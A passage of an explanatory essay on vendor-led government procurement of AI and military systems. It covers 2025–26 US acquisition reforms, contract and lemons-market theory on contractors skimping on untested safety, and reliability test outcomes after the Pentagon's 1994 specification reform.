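# Vendor-led procurement and safety requirements in government purchases of AI

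## What does it mean for a vendor to set the agenda?

Government procurement is how public bodies buy goods and services from private suppliers. In the past few years it has come to include general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build these models for the whole market, publish prices and terms of use, and then offer the finished product to governments. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) awarded four companies contracts worth up to $800 million in total for military applications of their models. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) describes AI contracts as a very small but fast-growing part of military spending.

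In textbook procurement, which is demand-led, the buyer first states what it needs and suppliers then compete to meet those needs. In supply-led, or vendor-led, procurement, the supplier's existing product, terms and tests largely determine what the government buys. A government that gets involved only after the product is finished may find it harder to insist on safety properties, tests or disclosure, though whether it does is an open question.

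Economists of innovation use an older pair of terms, technology push and demand pull, for a similar contrast. In the technology push account, innovation starts from what science and firms can make. For example, a laboratory finds that larger language models can write code, builds one, and then looks for customers. In the demand pull account, innovation starts from what users want. For example, an air force asks for an aircraft that radar cannot easily see, and firms do the research because somebody has promised to pay for the result.

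Push and pull describe where a technology came from, while supply-led and demand-led describe who decides what a particular purchase includes, so the two pairs don't match exactly. A ministry can choose a chatbot that nobody in government asked for and still require it to meet a strict specification before paying.

### The same purchase, done both ways

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that answers claimants' questions. In the demand-led version, the agency makes every decision except whether firms bid, how they design the software and what they charge. It starts from a need. Its staff take six weeks to answer a letter, and it decides to spend money on fixing that. It turns the need into a requirement, a written statement of what the software must do, such as answer in four languages, cite the regulation behind each answer, and never reveal one claimant's file to another. Then it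 writes the solicitation, the public document that invites bids and sets out the contract the winner will sign. It selects among the bidders by criteria it announced in advance. Before taking delivery it runs an acceptance test, say 2,000 real questions with a maximum error rate that it chose itself, and it pays when the software passes. For the years of support that follow, the contract obliges the supplier to repair faults and to ask before changing anything the agency has tested.

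In the supply-led version, a company already sells an AI assistant and comes to the agency with a demonstration. Officials learn what they might want by watching the product, so the need is partly the company's idea. The requirement shrinks to a description of the problem or a list of the product's features, so the company has largely decided that too. The solicitation may be an open call for whatever firms can offer, or just an order from the company's price list. The agency still selects the product, but only from the few that exist. For acceptance, it relies on the company's published results, perhaps with a short trial. It pays by subscription, at the company's rates, from the day the accounts open. The company also decides about support. It updates and retires models for all its customers at once, so the system staff use in the spring may differ from the one they tried in the autumn.

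Most purchases are led partly by the vendor and partly by the buyer, so it helps to check who controlled each step before blaming the vendor. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the US Army's augmented-reality headset as a commercial Microsoft product modified for soldiers, under a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. Toh and Gledhill recount that, four years after the first award, the Pentagon's inspector general found that programme officials had still not defined "minimum user acceptance levels". The purchase began with a vendor's product, but setting those levels was the Army's job, so this looks more like a buyer failing to do its part than a vendor taking control.

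### Four kinds of safety requirement

A safety requirement is a binding demand by the buyer, and it can concern four different things.

Behaviour requirements cover what the system does and refuses to do, such as the benefits agency's rule that the assistant must never reveal another person's file. Testing requirements set out which trials the system must pass and who runs them. For military AI, Toh and Gledhill want testers to try the software against documented forms of hacking and against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail). Disclosure requirements oblige the supplier to hand over information, such as how it trained and refined a model. Toh and Gledhill complain that technology contractors often reveal such information only in part. Permitted-use requirements set out what the buyer may do with the system. A contract might forbid officers to use a model to select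 targets without a human decision.

Permitted use is an exception because the vendor may want tighter limits than the government. AI companies publish their own usage policies, and a government can respond with an any-lawful-use term, which lets it use the model for any lawful purpose regardless of the vendor's policy.

A company can control the product, the evidence about the product, or the contract terms without controlling the other two. In *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, Green (2026), a US Army acquisition officer, recommends open-source software partly because the military can review it down to the source code. The military can then produce its own evidence about a product that outsiders made. Conversely, a 2025 Senate bill proposed an alternative testing route for military programmes that, on Toh and Gledhill's reading, would rely substantially on industry to test its own work. Under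 such a rule, the Pentagon could write the entire specification and still depend on the contractor to learn whether the system met it. For safety, control of the evidence probably matters most, because a buyer who cannot check a behaviour requirement has only the vendor's word that the system satisfies it.

### Commercial products and other transaction agreements

Most US federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rule book more than forty years old that adds many government-specific terms to a contract. Officials have two legal ways to avoid much of the FAR.

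One option is to buy a commercial product, meaning a product of a type that firms sell to the public. Toh and Gledhill object that Congress has stretched this category to cover technology that firms developed mainly for military use, as long as products of the same type have civilian customers. The Army's licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse satellite and drone imagery, count as commercial, as do the autonomous underwater drones that Anduril supplies to the Navy.

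Their evidence of harm concerns price. Sellers of commercial products need not certify their cost data, and Honeywell doubled the price of a helicopter engine after it gained commercial status. This is not direct evidence about safety, but the reasoning behind the exemption is relevant to safety too. The government gives up a right to information because it assumes that a public market has already disciplined the seller, and it is hard to see what public market could have tested a system for handling classified imagery.

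The second route is the other transaction agreement, a contract outside the FAR in which the parties negotiate most of the terms. GAO says the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first authorized these agreements in 1989, for research projects at the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and later extended the authority to the whole department and to prototypes and production. A firm that wins a prototype agreement in competition and delivers a successful prototype can receive the production work without competing again.

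Pentagon commitments under these agreements, excluding pure research, grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Most of the rise came by 2021, when commitments reached nearly $17 billion, including $3.4 billion for a Covid vaccine.

Writing a contract without the FAR's standard rules does not in itself favour either side. An official can write in a stricter test than the FAR would have required, or forget to include one. Some buyers seem to regard the standard rules as protection. Of 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move to ordinary FAR contracts after the prototype stage, and officials cited better protections and more insight into contractors' costs. GAO drew those 18 from missile defence, artillery and satellites, so they are a poor guide to AI. Officials on one of them, a software-heavy Space Force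 command system, wanted to go straight from prototype to production, and thought this route suited software better than hardware.

### The commercial-first reforms

Both routes are decades old. Since 2025 the US government has been turning them from options into defaults.

In a March 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transaction agreements and commercial solutions openings the default way to acquire software (Department of Defense, 2025). In a commercial solutions opening, the government invites firms to propose what they have, and the call can stay open or reopen through the year. The number of awards and modifications of other transaction agreements rose only slightly in the first half of 2025. Figures from GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*, a market analysis for contractors, add up to 3,918 between January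 and June, against 3,858 in the same months of 2024. However, the memo had been in force for less than four of those six months, and the count leaves out the size of the deals.

In April 2025 President Trump signed three executive orders on purchasing. The one most relevant to who sets requirements is the White House's *Executive Order 14271* (2025), which requires agencies to buy commercial products and services "to the maximum extent practicable". Trump presented it as enforcement of a law from 1994, the year the Pentagon also gave up many of its own technical specifications. A contracting officer who wants something non-commercial must explain why, attach market research and a price analysis, and get written approval from the agency's senior procurement executive. Off-the-shelf purchases don't need this approval. An officer who wants a system built from the start to the government's own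 safety specification must therefore justify it, but can still ask a vendor for a safer version of an existing product, because the order counts products "that can be modified" as commercial.

The second order, number 14275, led to a rewrite of the whole FAR. Agencies began using streamlined text in 2025 through temporary deviations, and formal proposals followed in June and September 2026. By late September the rule-writers had opened eight of twelve planned rulemakings, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley. Wiley expects some of the largest effects to come from the part on commercial products, where the proposals cut procurement requirements. Pentagon contracting officers have used a revised version of that part since February 2026, ahead of a final rule. According to the White House budget office, a one-page tip sheet replaces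 five pages of regulation on written acquisition plans, and officials may sometimes plan orally (OMB, 2026). Vendors can help shape the rules by commenting on the proposals, and in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026), Ross Nodurft urged companies to do so.

The third order, number 14265, concerned defence and led to the most explicit break with demand-led buying. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 announced a move "from requirements-based acquisition to solutions-based acquisition". The military will present operational problems, companies will propose and demonstrate solutions, and solutions that work in the demonstration will become eligible for contracts.

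A companion memo, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), began to dismantle the system in which a joint military council validated requirement documents. The council will now rank problems each year, and a new office will present a suitable version of each to industry. The Army, Navy and Air Force can still set their own requirements and are encouraged to try "buy-before-build". In terms of the seven steps, the buyer still identifies the need, but the requirement comes later and depends partly on what firms have shown they can do.

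### The case for buying what exists

Supporters put speed first. In the speech that launched the November reforms, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and argued that an 85 percent solution in soldiers' hands today is better than a perfect one that never arrives. Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, largely agree. They think the danger of falling behind China now outweighs the danger of overspending, and note that systems fielded under the old process are often error-prone too. But they worry that the Pentagon will cut testing too much and that vague requirements will leave contractors unsure what is required.

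Toh and Gledhill find little evidence that testing or price disclosure causes the delays, and they cite former acquisition officials who blame the delays on too little of both. The 85 percent figure is also ambiguous. The strategy gives priority to equipment that arrives faster even if it does "not meet every requirement", and the unmet requirement could be a safeguard or a feature.

The second reason is access to better technology, which is hard to dispute for AI models. Green reports that the leading model companies raised $178 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about three times what the Pentagon requested for AI and related command systems for all of fiscal year 2027. No military service could build a rival model on that budget. But Green thinks the argument fails for applications built on top of the models. Using AI agents, he built a searchable database of acquisition law in under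 20 hours for about $1,700. He estimates that a contractor would have charged the government at least $840,000. The exact ratio means little, because it compares one enthusiast's prototype with an estimate from a formula. But if he is even roughly right, a government could again write its own requirements for applications, because it could build them itself.

Supporters also expect more bidders. The Pentagon's strategists note that the number of prime contractors has fallen from 51 at the end of the Cold War to five, and companies outside the defence industry have told GAO that government-specific terms are one reason they stay away. Such "nontraditional" firms make up 80 to 85 percent of the members of four contracting consortia that GAO studied, but the Pentagon doesn't track how much money reaches them, and the legal category includes Microsoft. In AI, the number of bidders may even be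 falling, as Toh and Gledhill report that the military is buying a growing number of AI capabilities from a single source without competition.

A buyer with many bidders in the first round may still have little choice later. Green, who wants the Pentagon to keep buying commercial models, warns that the large data platforms it has already bought take so much labour to connect and configure that it becomes reluctant to switch. The department is then locked in, meaning that leaving the supplier costs more than accepting worse terms, and in his view it has given up its leverage.

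## Does economic theory predict that buyers lose control of safety?

Economic research on contracts that cannot cover everything predicts that a supplier will tend to skimp on any quality the contract leaves out, unless something besides the contract stops it. Research on where innovations come from supplied the terms "push" and "pull", but it was not about safety.

### Push, pull and the missing question

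The classic evidence for demand pull comes from railways. *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (Schmookler, 1962) compared American railway patents with railway investment and share prices over about a century. All three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912.

If inventions had caused the investment, patents should have turned upwards first. They generally turned one to three years later, and even after allowing for delays at the patent office, they at best kept pace with investment. Schmookler tried again with a list of about 250 important inventions, settling every doubtful date in favour of the theory that inventions lead, and still found no consistent lead. He argued that an improvement to a product earns more when the product sells more, so inventors do more in good years than in bad ones. He called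 the findings tentative and exempted the pioneering inventions that create an industry. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) repeated the exercise on 443 corporations and found a weaker but still substantial link.

If inventors follow expected sales, as Schmookler argued, a customer influences innovation in proportion to what it will spend, however carefully it writes its requirements. An air force that is the only buyer of stealth aircraft can have a strong influence, but a ministry that provides a small share of a chatbot company's revenue can't.

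Later researchers studied individual firms and made a bolder claim, that market demand is the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and judged many of their findings invalid, mainly because the researchers defined demand so broadly that it included other influences. If an engineer noticing that a part keeps breaking counts as demand, for instance, then almost every invention is demand-led. The researchers also investigated different questions, so their results could not be combined. AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, a summary of the same paper, lists further faults, such as using evidence about how inventions spread to draw conclusions about how they arise.

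Two American studies show how much the answer depended on a study's design. Project Hindsight, run by the Pentagon, looked back only twenty years from each technology. A rival study, TRACES, looked back much further and gave far more weight to early science unrelated to military needs (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that supply and demand both matter, but this settles little. Fourteen years later, Chidamber and Kon (1993) still found the evidence inconclusive in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*.

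The economist Giovanni Dosi had meanwhile rejected both demand pull and technology push. According to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a summary of his 1982 paper, he objected that demand pull reduces progress to choosing among technologies already available, while technology push leaves out economic activity. He proposed instead the technological paradigm, an idea shared among engineers of which problems matter and what a solution looks like. Economists in this tradition usually hold that science opens a paradigm, and that demand then helps choose between paradigms and steers the one chosen. But *Technology Push, Demand Pull And The Shaping Of Technological Paradigms* (2002), a history of twentieth-century computing, identifies some periods in which demand opened paradigms.

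Some of this reached purchasing policy in Europe. In 2004 the French, German and British governments urged the European Council to use public procurement to spur innovation. Edler and Georghiou (2007) made the academic case in *Public Procurement and Innovation*, arguing that governments had neglected demand as a source of innovation and that their own purchases were one of the main tools for creating that demand.

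Studies of demand pull and technology push measure inventions, patents and commercial success. A patent for a better brake counts the same as a patent for a faster engine. So even decisive evidence for either theory would not have shown whether buyers who lead get safer products than buyers who follow.

### The contractor who cuts what the contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) is the starting point for a theory that does deal with quality. It covers when a government should run a service with its own employees and when it should hire a company, with prisons as the main case. Its explanation of why contractors cut quality carries over directly to AI procurement, but its conclusions about when to hire a company do not, because it does not compare vendor-led with buyer-led purchases.

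In the model, the government and a manager sign a long-term contract for a basic service at a fixed price. The contract is incomplete, because nobody can list in advance every situation that will come up. After signing, the manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves the manager c(e) but lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth b(e) to society. Improvement effort adds β(i), after its own costs. Starting from a benefit B₀ and a cost C₀, the results are:

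Benefit to society = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

Cost to the manager = C₀ − c(e)

The contract is too vague to forbid either change, so the outcome depends on who may approve changes it doesn't mention. A private contractor who controls the prison can hire cheaper guards without asking the government. To be paid for an improvement, though, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. A public employee running the prison needs approval for both kinds of change.

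An extra unit of effort costs 1. The best outcome for society is to keep cutting costs until one more unit of effort brings in exactly 1 of savings, after subtracting the damage to quality:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The private contractor stops at a different point:

c′(e) = 1

The contractor's calculation omits the damage term because somebody else bears the damage. The contractor therefore cuts costs too far, even without malice. The socially optimal effort on improvements is where β′(i) = 1, but the contractor keeps only half the gain and stops earlier, at ½β′(i) = 1. The public employee does too little of both cost-cutting and improvement, because the employee has to share the gains from each and may also be replaceable.

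The contractor is therefore always cheaper, but quality may be higher or lower, because a contractor puts more effort than an employee into cutting costs and usually more into improving quality. Hart and colleagues favour contractors for rubbish collection, where a badly trained worker does little harm. They lean towards public provision for prisons, where the harm from cost-cutting may offset most of the savings and there is little room for innovation.

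Their evidence on prisons is thin, as they admit, but it illustrates how contracts can be incomplete in practice. The American Correctional Association published 463 standards that a government could write into a contract. Most required a prison to have a written policy on some matter without specifying what the policy must contain. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. State evaluators suspected that the prisons reported injuries differently, and rated all three highly.

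ESMOR's contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey specified what types of workers it should hire. The company still managed, within those terms, to hire guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. But ESMOR had also broken the contract on training, and the immigration service had not done all it could to enforce it, so a better-drafted contract would have solved only part of the problem.

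Hart and colleagues favor private suppliers for weapons, their closest example to military AI. They say cost-cutting could do serious damage, but the government can mostly prevent it by setting well-specified performance requirements, and private firms have stronger reasons to innovate. Their argument depends on those requirements. A ministry can measure how far a missile flies, but it is much harder to specify, let alone verify, that a language model will never reveal a confidential file whatever a user types. A ministry that accepts the vendor's standard terms may not have tried to set such a requirement.

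### A test that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 30

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant to the benefits agency of the previous section under a fixed-price contract that doesn't mention adversarial tests. A programme of these tests would cost the vendor 10 and cut the chance of a serious leak by ten percentage points. Such a leak would cost the agency 300, so the tests would reduce the agency's expected loss by 30.

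The vendor skips the tests and saves 10, but the agency is worse off by 30, so together they are worse off by 20. This case lies outside the model because Hart and colleagues assume that cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves. They add that cases where it does are easy to analyse, and the vendor's reasoning is the same either way.

Now suppose the agency adds a verifiable term, meaning one whose breach it could prove to a court. The vendor must run a fixed list of attacks and hand over the logs, and the agency spends 5 on staff to read them. If competition forces the vendor to price at cost, the price rises by 10. The agency then pays 15 to avoid a loss of 30. The term would be worth having as long as monitoring cost less than 20.

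If the agency asks for the same term after signing, when it can't easily switch vendors, it can no longer use competition to bargain. The tests are still worth 15 to the two parties together, after testing and monitoring costs, but the vendor gets half of that under the model's equal split.

| What happens | Does the vendor test? | Vendor's gain | Agency's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract is silent | No | 0 | 0 |
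| The agency adds the term before signing | Yes | 0 | 15 |
| The agency negotiates the term after signing | Yes | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The contract is silent, but skipping the tests would cost the vendor 12 in reputation | Yes | −10, instead of −12 | 30 |

This is the best theoretical reason to think the order of events matters. A government that considers safety only after choosing the product can still get the tests, but it pays more for them. How much more depends on how locked in the government is and on whether the vendor priced below cost to win the account.

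The last row is the best reason to think that the order may not matter. Suppose that skipping the tests adds a 4 percent chance of a public failure that would lose the vendor 300 in other business. The expected loss of 12 is more than the tests cost, so the vendor runs them and the agency gets their full benefit without requiring them. Companies that sell to many customers have more of this business to lose than a contractor with one military customer. But if that chance drops to 2 percent, the expected loss falls to 6 and the vendor skips the tests. Failures in classified systems are especially likely to stay out of the news, which lowers the chance.

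### Quality that the buyer cannot see

In the model of Hart and colleagues, the government can see that the contractor has cut quality but can't prove it in court. Buyers of AI are often worse off, because they can't tell whether the vendor tested properly.

In a 1970 paper, *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then the price again. In the worst case, only the bad cars are left.

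With the numbers above, suppose that half of all vendors run the tests and the agency can't tell which. The agency would pay up to 15 extra for any assistant, half of the 30 that testing is worth. A vendor that tests keeps 5 of that after covering the cost of testing, while one that skips the tests keeps all 15. So vendors stop testing, and the agency, expecting this, offers less. Once fewer than a third of vendors test, the extra payment no longer covers the cost of testing.

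More bidders may not mean better products, although that is one of the main hopes behind commercial-first purchasing. Hart and colleagues argue that competition works well when customers can judge what they are getting, and that under ideal conditions it makes private suppliers choose exactly the quality society would want. But in their example of hospitals, patients often can't tell that a hospital has saved money by leaving out care, so they don't leave for a better one. An agency that compares chatbots by price, speed and an impressive demonstration is in much the same position, so competition will improve the qualities the agency can compare and may erode the others.

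Akerlof's argument also implies that careful vendors have reason to want scrutiny. A company that has paid for thorough testing loses sales to cheaper rivals unless it can prove that its product is safer, so it should welcome guarantees and independent certificates. The argument therefore predicts that some of the pressure for safety requirements will come from vendors.

### An experiment in asking for less

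*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence on what happens when a military buyer stops specifying what it wants, although it concerns innovation rather than safety. It examines a US Air Force programme that gives small firms research awards. In the programme's Conventional competitions, the Air Force named the technology it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran Open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

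Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above the cutoff score for an award with firms just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, since better firms win more often. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, so no single official could easily push a favourite above the cutoff. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

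Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, or 69 percent of the sample average. It also raised the chance of getting venture capital by about 12 points and a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a Conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, even though it was worth about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an Open award. Conventional winners did become more likely to win further awards from the same programme, though that result is only weakly significant. Howell and colleagues call this lock-in, meaning a closed circle of repeat winners, and it appeared with the Conventional awards, for which the buyer had written the specification.

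The finding that openness itself helped seems fairly solid, even though Open competitions also attracted different firms. One was the defence start-up Anduril, whose first government contract was an Open award in 2019 and which the Air Force chose in 2024 as one of two companies to build a new drone aircraft. But the effect also held among 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before applying to an Open one, and within the Conventional programme, awards on loosely worded topics led to more patents than awards on narrow ones. The wide margins of error leave the exact sizes of the effects uncertain, and one of the researchers, Rathje, is from the Air Force.

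Howell and colleagues think it helped because firms knew of useful technologies that the military hadn't heard of. This is a problem for demand-led buying, since buyers can't specify what they don't know exists. The same could be true of safety, because a vendor may know of ways its model can fail, or ways to test it, that wouldn't occur to an official writing a requirement.

None of the study's outcomes measures safety, reliability or performance in a test. The study counts any later military contract the firm wins outside the programme as "technology adoption", even if the contract is for a different technology. An initial Open award pays for only three months' work, ending in a feasibility report, and the Air Force could still set a strict acceptance test in the contract that follows. The study therefore supports letting firms suggest what to build, but it does not test whether the buyer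 should decide how safe it has to be. Congress has since required every part of the Pentagon with such a research programme to hold Open competitions.

### Where theory predicts harm and where it doesn't

Contract theory predicts harm from a vendor-led purchase when three conditions hold at once. The vendor must save money by leaving out a safeguard. The contract must omit the safeguard or describe it too vaguely for the buyer to prove a breach. The vendor must also expect little punishment outside the contract, because failures stay hidden or the customer can't leave. Secrecy and high switching costs make it plausible that military purchases meet all three conditions.

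The prediction weakens or disappears if one of its conditions does not hold. A buyer that can check a safeguard cheaply can demand it in the contract, even for a product somebody else designed. In the US, the 2025 executive order on commercial products leaves room for this by allowing agencies to ask for modifications. If a vendor's other customers insist on the same safeguard, the government gets it too, though banks and retailers are unlikely to insist on tests of military targeting.

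Vendors may also improve safety. In the model of Hart and colleagues, contractors generally put more effort into improving quality than public employees do, as long as somebody will pay for the result. A new method for stopping a model from leaking files would be one such improvement. The theory supports leaving more to the vendor when safety depends mainly on inventing such methods, but it supports having the buyer insist on tedious checks that nobody sees when safety depends on those.

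All of this assumes that officials are trying to get a good deal for the public. Hart and colleagues note that a corrupt or lazy official may write bad contracts, overpay, and fail to supervise the contractor or enforce the terms. They count this against contracting out, because the government is then stuck with the arrangement. It is equally a problem for demand-led procurement, which requires more of officials at every step.

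## What happened to reliability after the Pentagon gave up its own specifications in 1994?

If suppliers skimp on whatever a contract leaves out, a buyer that suddenly drops many requirements from its contracts should get worse products. The Pentagon came close to doing this in 1994, when it told its programme managers to stop dictating how contractors designed, built and tested weapons. In the following years, weapons did badly in reliability tests, and probably worse than before. It is much harder to show that the reform was the cause, because the Pentagon was losing many of its engineers and testers at the same time.

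### Thirty thousand documents

In the early 1990s the Pentagon had about 30,000 military specifications and standards, known together as milspecs. A specification described a product, and a standard described how to make, test or manage it. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) gives the example of an electrical circuit. A specification might name the kind of wire, and a standard would set out how to fasten it and which tests to run. The Pentagon used milspecs to make equipment from different firms work together and survive extreme conditions, and to protect itself against fraud.

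Some of the Pentagon's specifications were absurd. In *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?*, the Air Force contracting officer McNally (1998) mentions military specifications for dog combs, tacos and fruitcakes. One for white gloves led a manufacturer to set up a separate assembly line and charge $32 a pair, when it sold nearly identical gloves to the public for $20. The problem was more serious in electronics, where commercial firms brought out new designs every three or four years and the Pentagon every eight to ten, so many military systems were obsolete by the time soldiers received them.

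On 29 June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the Pentagon's order of preference for specifications in a memo, *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994). Programmes now had to use performance specifications, which state the result the buyer wants and how to check it, but not how to achieve it. Where that wasn't practical, they had to use a non-government standard, such as one from an industry association. Military specifications became a last resort, and using one to buy a new system required a waiver, usually from the official who decided whether the programme could proceed. Perry made an exception for naval nuclear reactors.

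The waiver was new, but the Pentagon had officially encouraged performance specifications since 1952, according to the Department of Defense's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15*. Between 1994 and 2000, the Pentagon reviewed over 29,000 documents, cancelled 6,100 without replacement and replaced another 3,500.

The 1994 change was only partly a move towards vendor-led buying. An army still sets the requirement when it asks for a radio that runs 200 hours between failures and leaves the design to the contractor. But Perry also gave up some of the checking by telling the services to replace some testing and inspection with process controls, which monitor how a factory works instead of examining its products.

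In 1994 Congress also passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which President Trump's 2025 order on commercial products is meant to enforce. According to McNally, the Act widened the definition of a commercial product, directed agencies to prefer commercial products over military ones, and exempted commercial sellers from providing detailed cost and pricing data.

Perry expected the milspec reform to cost money in its first year and save billions of dollars after that, including about $700 million from electronics. GAO found no reliable data behind these numbers. The team that designed the reform was supposed to quantify its benefits, but put dollar figures on only two of its 24 recommendations. Four years later McNally cited savings of more than $2 billion, which he called anecdotal and credited partly to other reforms. In one of the few documented examples, which predates the memo,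 two Army commands avoided $42 million in test and inspection costs over ten months, mostly by using process controls.

Officials then went further than Perry had asked. McNally says the Army had an unwritten rule that a programme manager who wanted approval should not use any milspecs. Some managers copied a milspec's text into the contract without naming it. The aerospace industry's trade association complained that the Pentagon was cancelling documents that represented the best commercial practice, which left companies to write replacements.

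### Test, find the fault, fix it, test again

Reliability is the probability that a system will do its job for a given time, under given conditions, without failing. Engineers often measure it by the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the total running time divided by the number of failures. If ten radios run for 100 hours each and fail 20 times in all, the MTBF is 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 hours. When failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of getting through a mission of t hours is:

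Reliability = e^(−t/MTBF)

A radio with a mean time between failures of 50 hours has an 82 percent chance of completing a ten-hour patrol without failing. At 200 hours, the chance is 95 percent.

Reliability growth testing is a way to raise the MTBF from 50 hours to 200. The developer runs early prototypes until something breaks, works out why, changes the design and runs them again. Suppose half of the 20 failures came from one connector that shakes loose. With a better connector, the radios fail ten times in the next 1,000 hours, and the MTBF doubles to 100 hours. The developer then looks for the next most common fault. Each fix is fairly cheap because the design isn't final yet.

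The Pentagon adopted this practice on industry's advice in the early 1970s and put it into a military standard in 1980, according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008), a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department. Programmes that used the practice between 1980 and 1988 raised their mean time between failures fourfold on average, but the Board doesn't compare them with similar programmes that didn't use it.

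In the mid-to-late 1990s most programmes dropped growth testing and relied instead on a test near the end of development to show that the system met its reliability requirement. The Board thought 35 years of experience had shown that this was ineffective without growth testing beforehand. A late test can reveal that the radio lasts only 50 hours, but by then it is usually too late to change the design much within the programme's budget.

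The Pentagon cancelled the 1980 standard in 1998, but industry kept following the standard's procedures, according to an appendix to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015). This is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that most development contracts had no strong growth programme. Contractors may have kept the paperwork and analysis but cut the long test runs that nobody was paying for.

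### What the tests found

After a system is developed, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use it in operational tests, under conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange. The testers judge whether the system is effective, meaning that it can carry out its mission when everything works, and whether it is suitable, meaning roughly that it works when needed and the military can maintain it. Reliability is part of suitability. A system meets its reliability requirement if it reaches the figure the Pentagon set for it, such as a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 200 hours.

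The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, collected many of the results in that 2015 report. The Navy figures come from the Defense Science Board.

| Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests | 41% met their reliability requirement |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests | 20% met their reliability requirement |
| 1997–2006 | Major Army systems | One-third met their reliability requirement |
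| 1999–2007 | 264 Navy test events | 67% suitable, 86% effective |
| 2006–2011 | 52 system evaluations sent to Congress | 50% missed their reliability threshold, 30% unsuitable |

The drop from 41 to 20 percent is the most striking result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The National Research Council presents the figures as covering the Pentagon's most expensive class of programme, but the Department of Defense's *DOD Guide for Achieving Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* (2005) traces them to a 2001 Army briefing and says only that they cover "some defense systems". The underlying charts also combine several kinds of test, and the categories differ between the two periods.

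The Pentagon's independent operational test office, DOT&E, judges each system before the decision on full-rate production. Its figures look much less severe than the Army's: of 170 systems since 1985, 30 percent had not demonstrated their required reliability. That can't be the same measure as the Army's, by which most tests failed even in the 1980s.

DOT&E was also worried about a decline. In fiscal year 2004 it judged seven of 14 systems unsuitable, compared with 36 of 126 since 1983. Three years later it reported that half of that year's eight systems were unsuitable and described this as a continuing downward trend. But its running total was then 103 suitable systems out of 144. If DOT&E counted the same way both times, only five of the 18 systems added in those three years were unsuitable, which is about the long-run rate. With so few systems a year, the rate varies widely. The share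 that missed their reliability thresholds ranged from 25 to 60 percent between 2008 and 2011.

The consequences of failure were mild. The Pentagon cancelled none of the 52 systems it evaluated between 2006 and 2011. The Defense Science Board found that the officials who certified a system as ready for its operational test usually knew about major shortcomings, and that poor suitability rarely delayed the test. A contractor could therefore miss a reliability requirement and still expect to make the sale, so writing the requirement into the contract gave it little reason to make the system more reliable.

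### Government testers lose their role

Before the reforms, government staff normally planned the developmental tests, took part in them and wrote their own evaluation of the results. The Defense Science Board found that by 2008 this had become the exception.

In the late 1990s the Army made government developmental testing optional for each programme. The number of soldiers in its developmental test workforce fell from 1,836 in 1991 to 61 in 2007, and the number of civilian officials fell by almost half. The Air Force tended to let the main contractor run and control the tests. It produced about 200 developmental test reports a year in the 1980s and about 50 a year from the mid-1990s. The Navy cut its test staff by only 10 percent and kept doing the testing itself.

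At one purchasing centre, the number of reliability engineers fell from 50 in 1997 to five in 2007. These engineers defined reliability criteria for solicitations and judged the contractor's progress. At another centre, officials signed the initial contract for a major system without any suitability requirements. The system's software crashed so often in the operational test that the testers gave up.

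Some contracts from the late 1990s also lacked the clauses that would have given the government access to the contractor's test data. Even when the government ran its own tests, it couldn't always share the results. McNally describes a government organisation that tested commercial power converters and planned to publish its findings online, but was deterred. Some vendors had blocked the release of such results by threatening to sue. Other military buyers of the same part then had to repeat the tests or trust the vendor.

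### Was the reform to blame?

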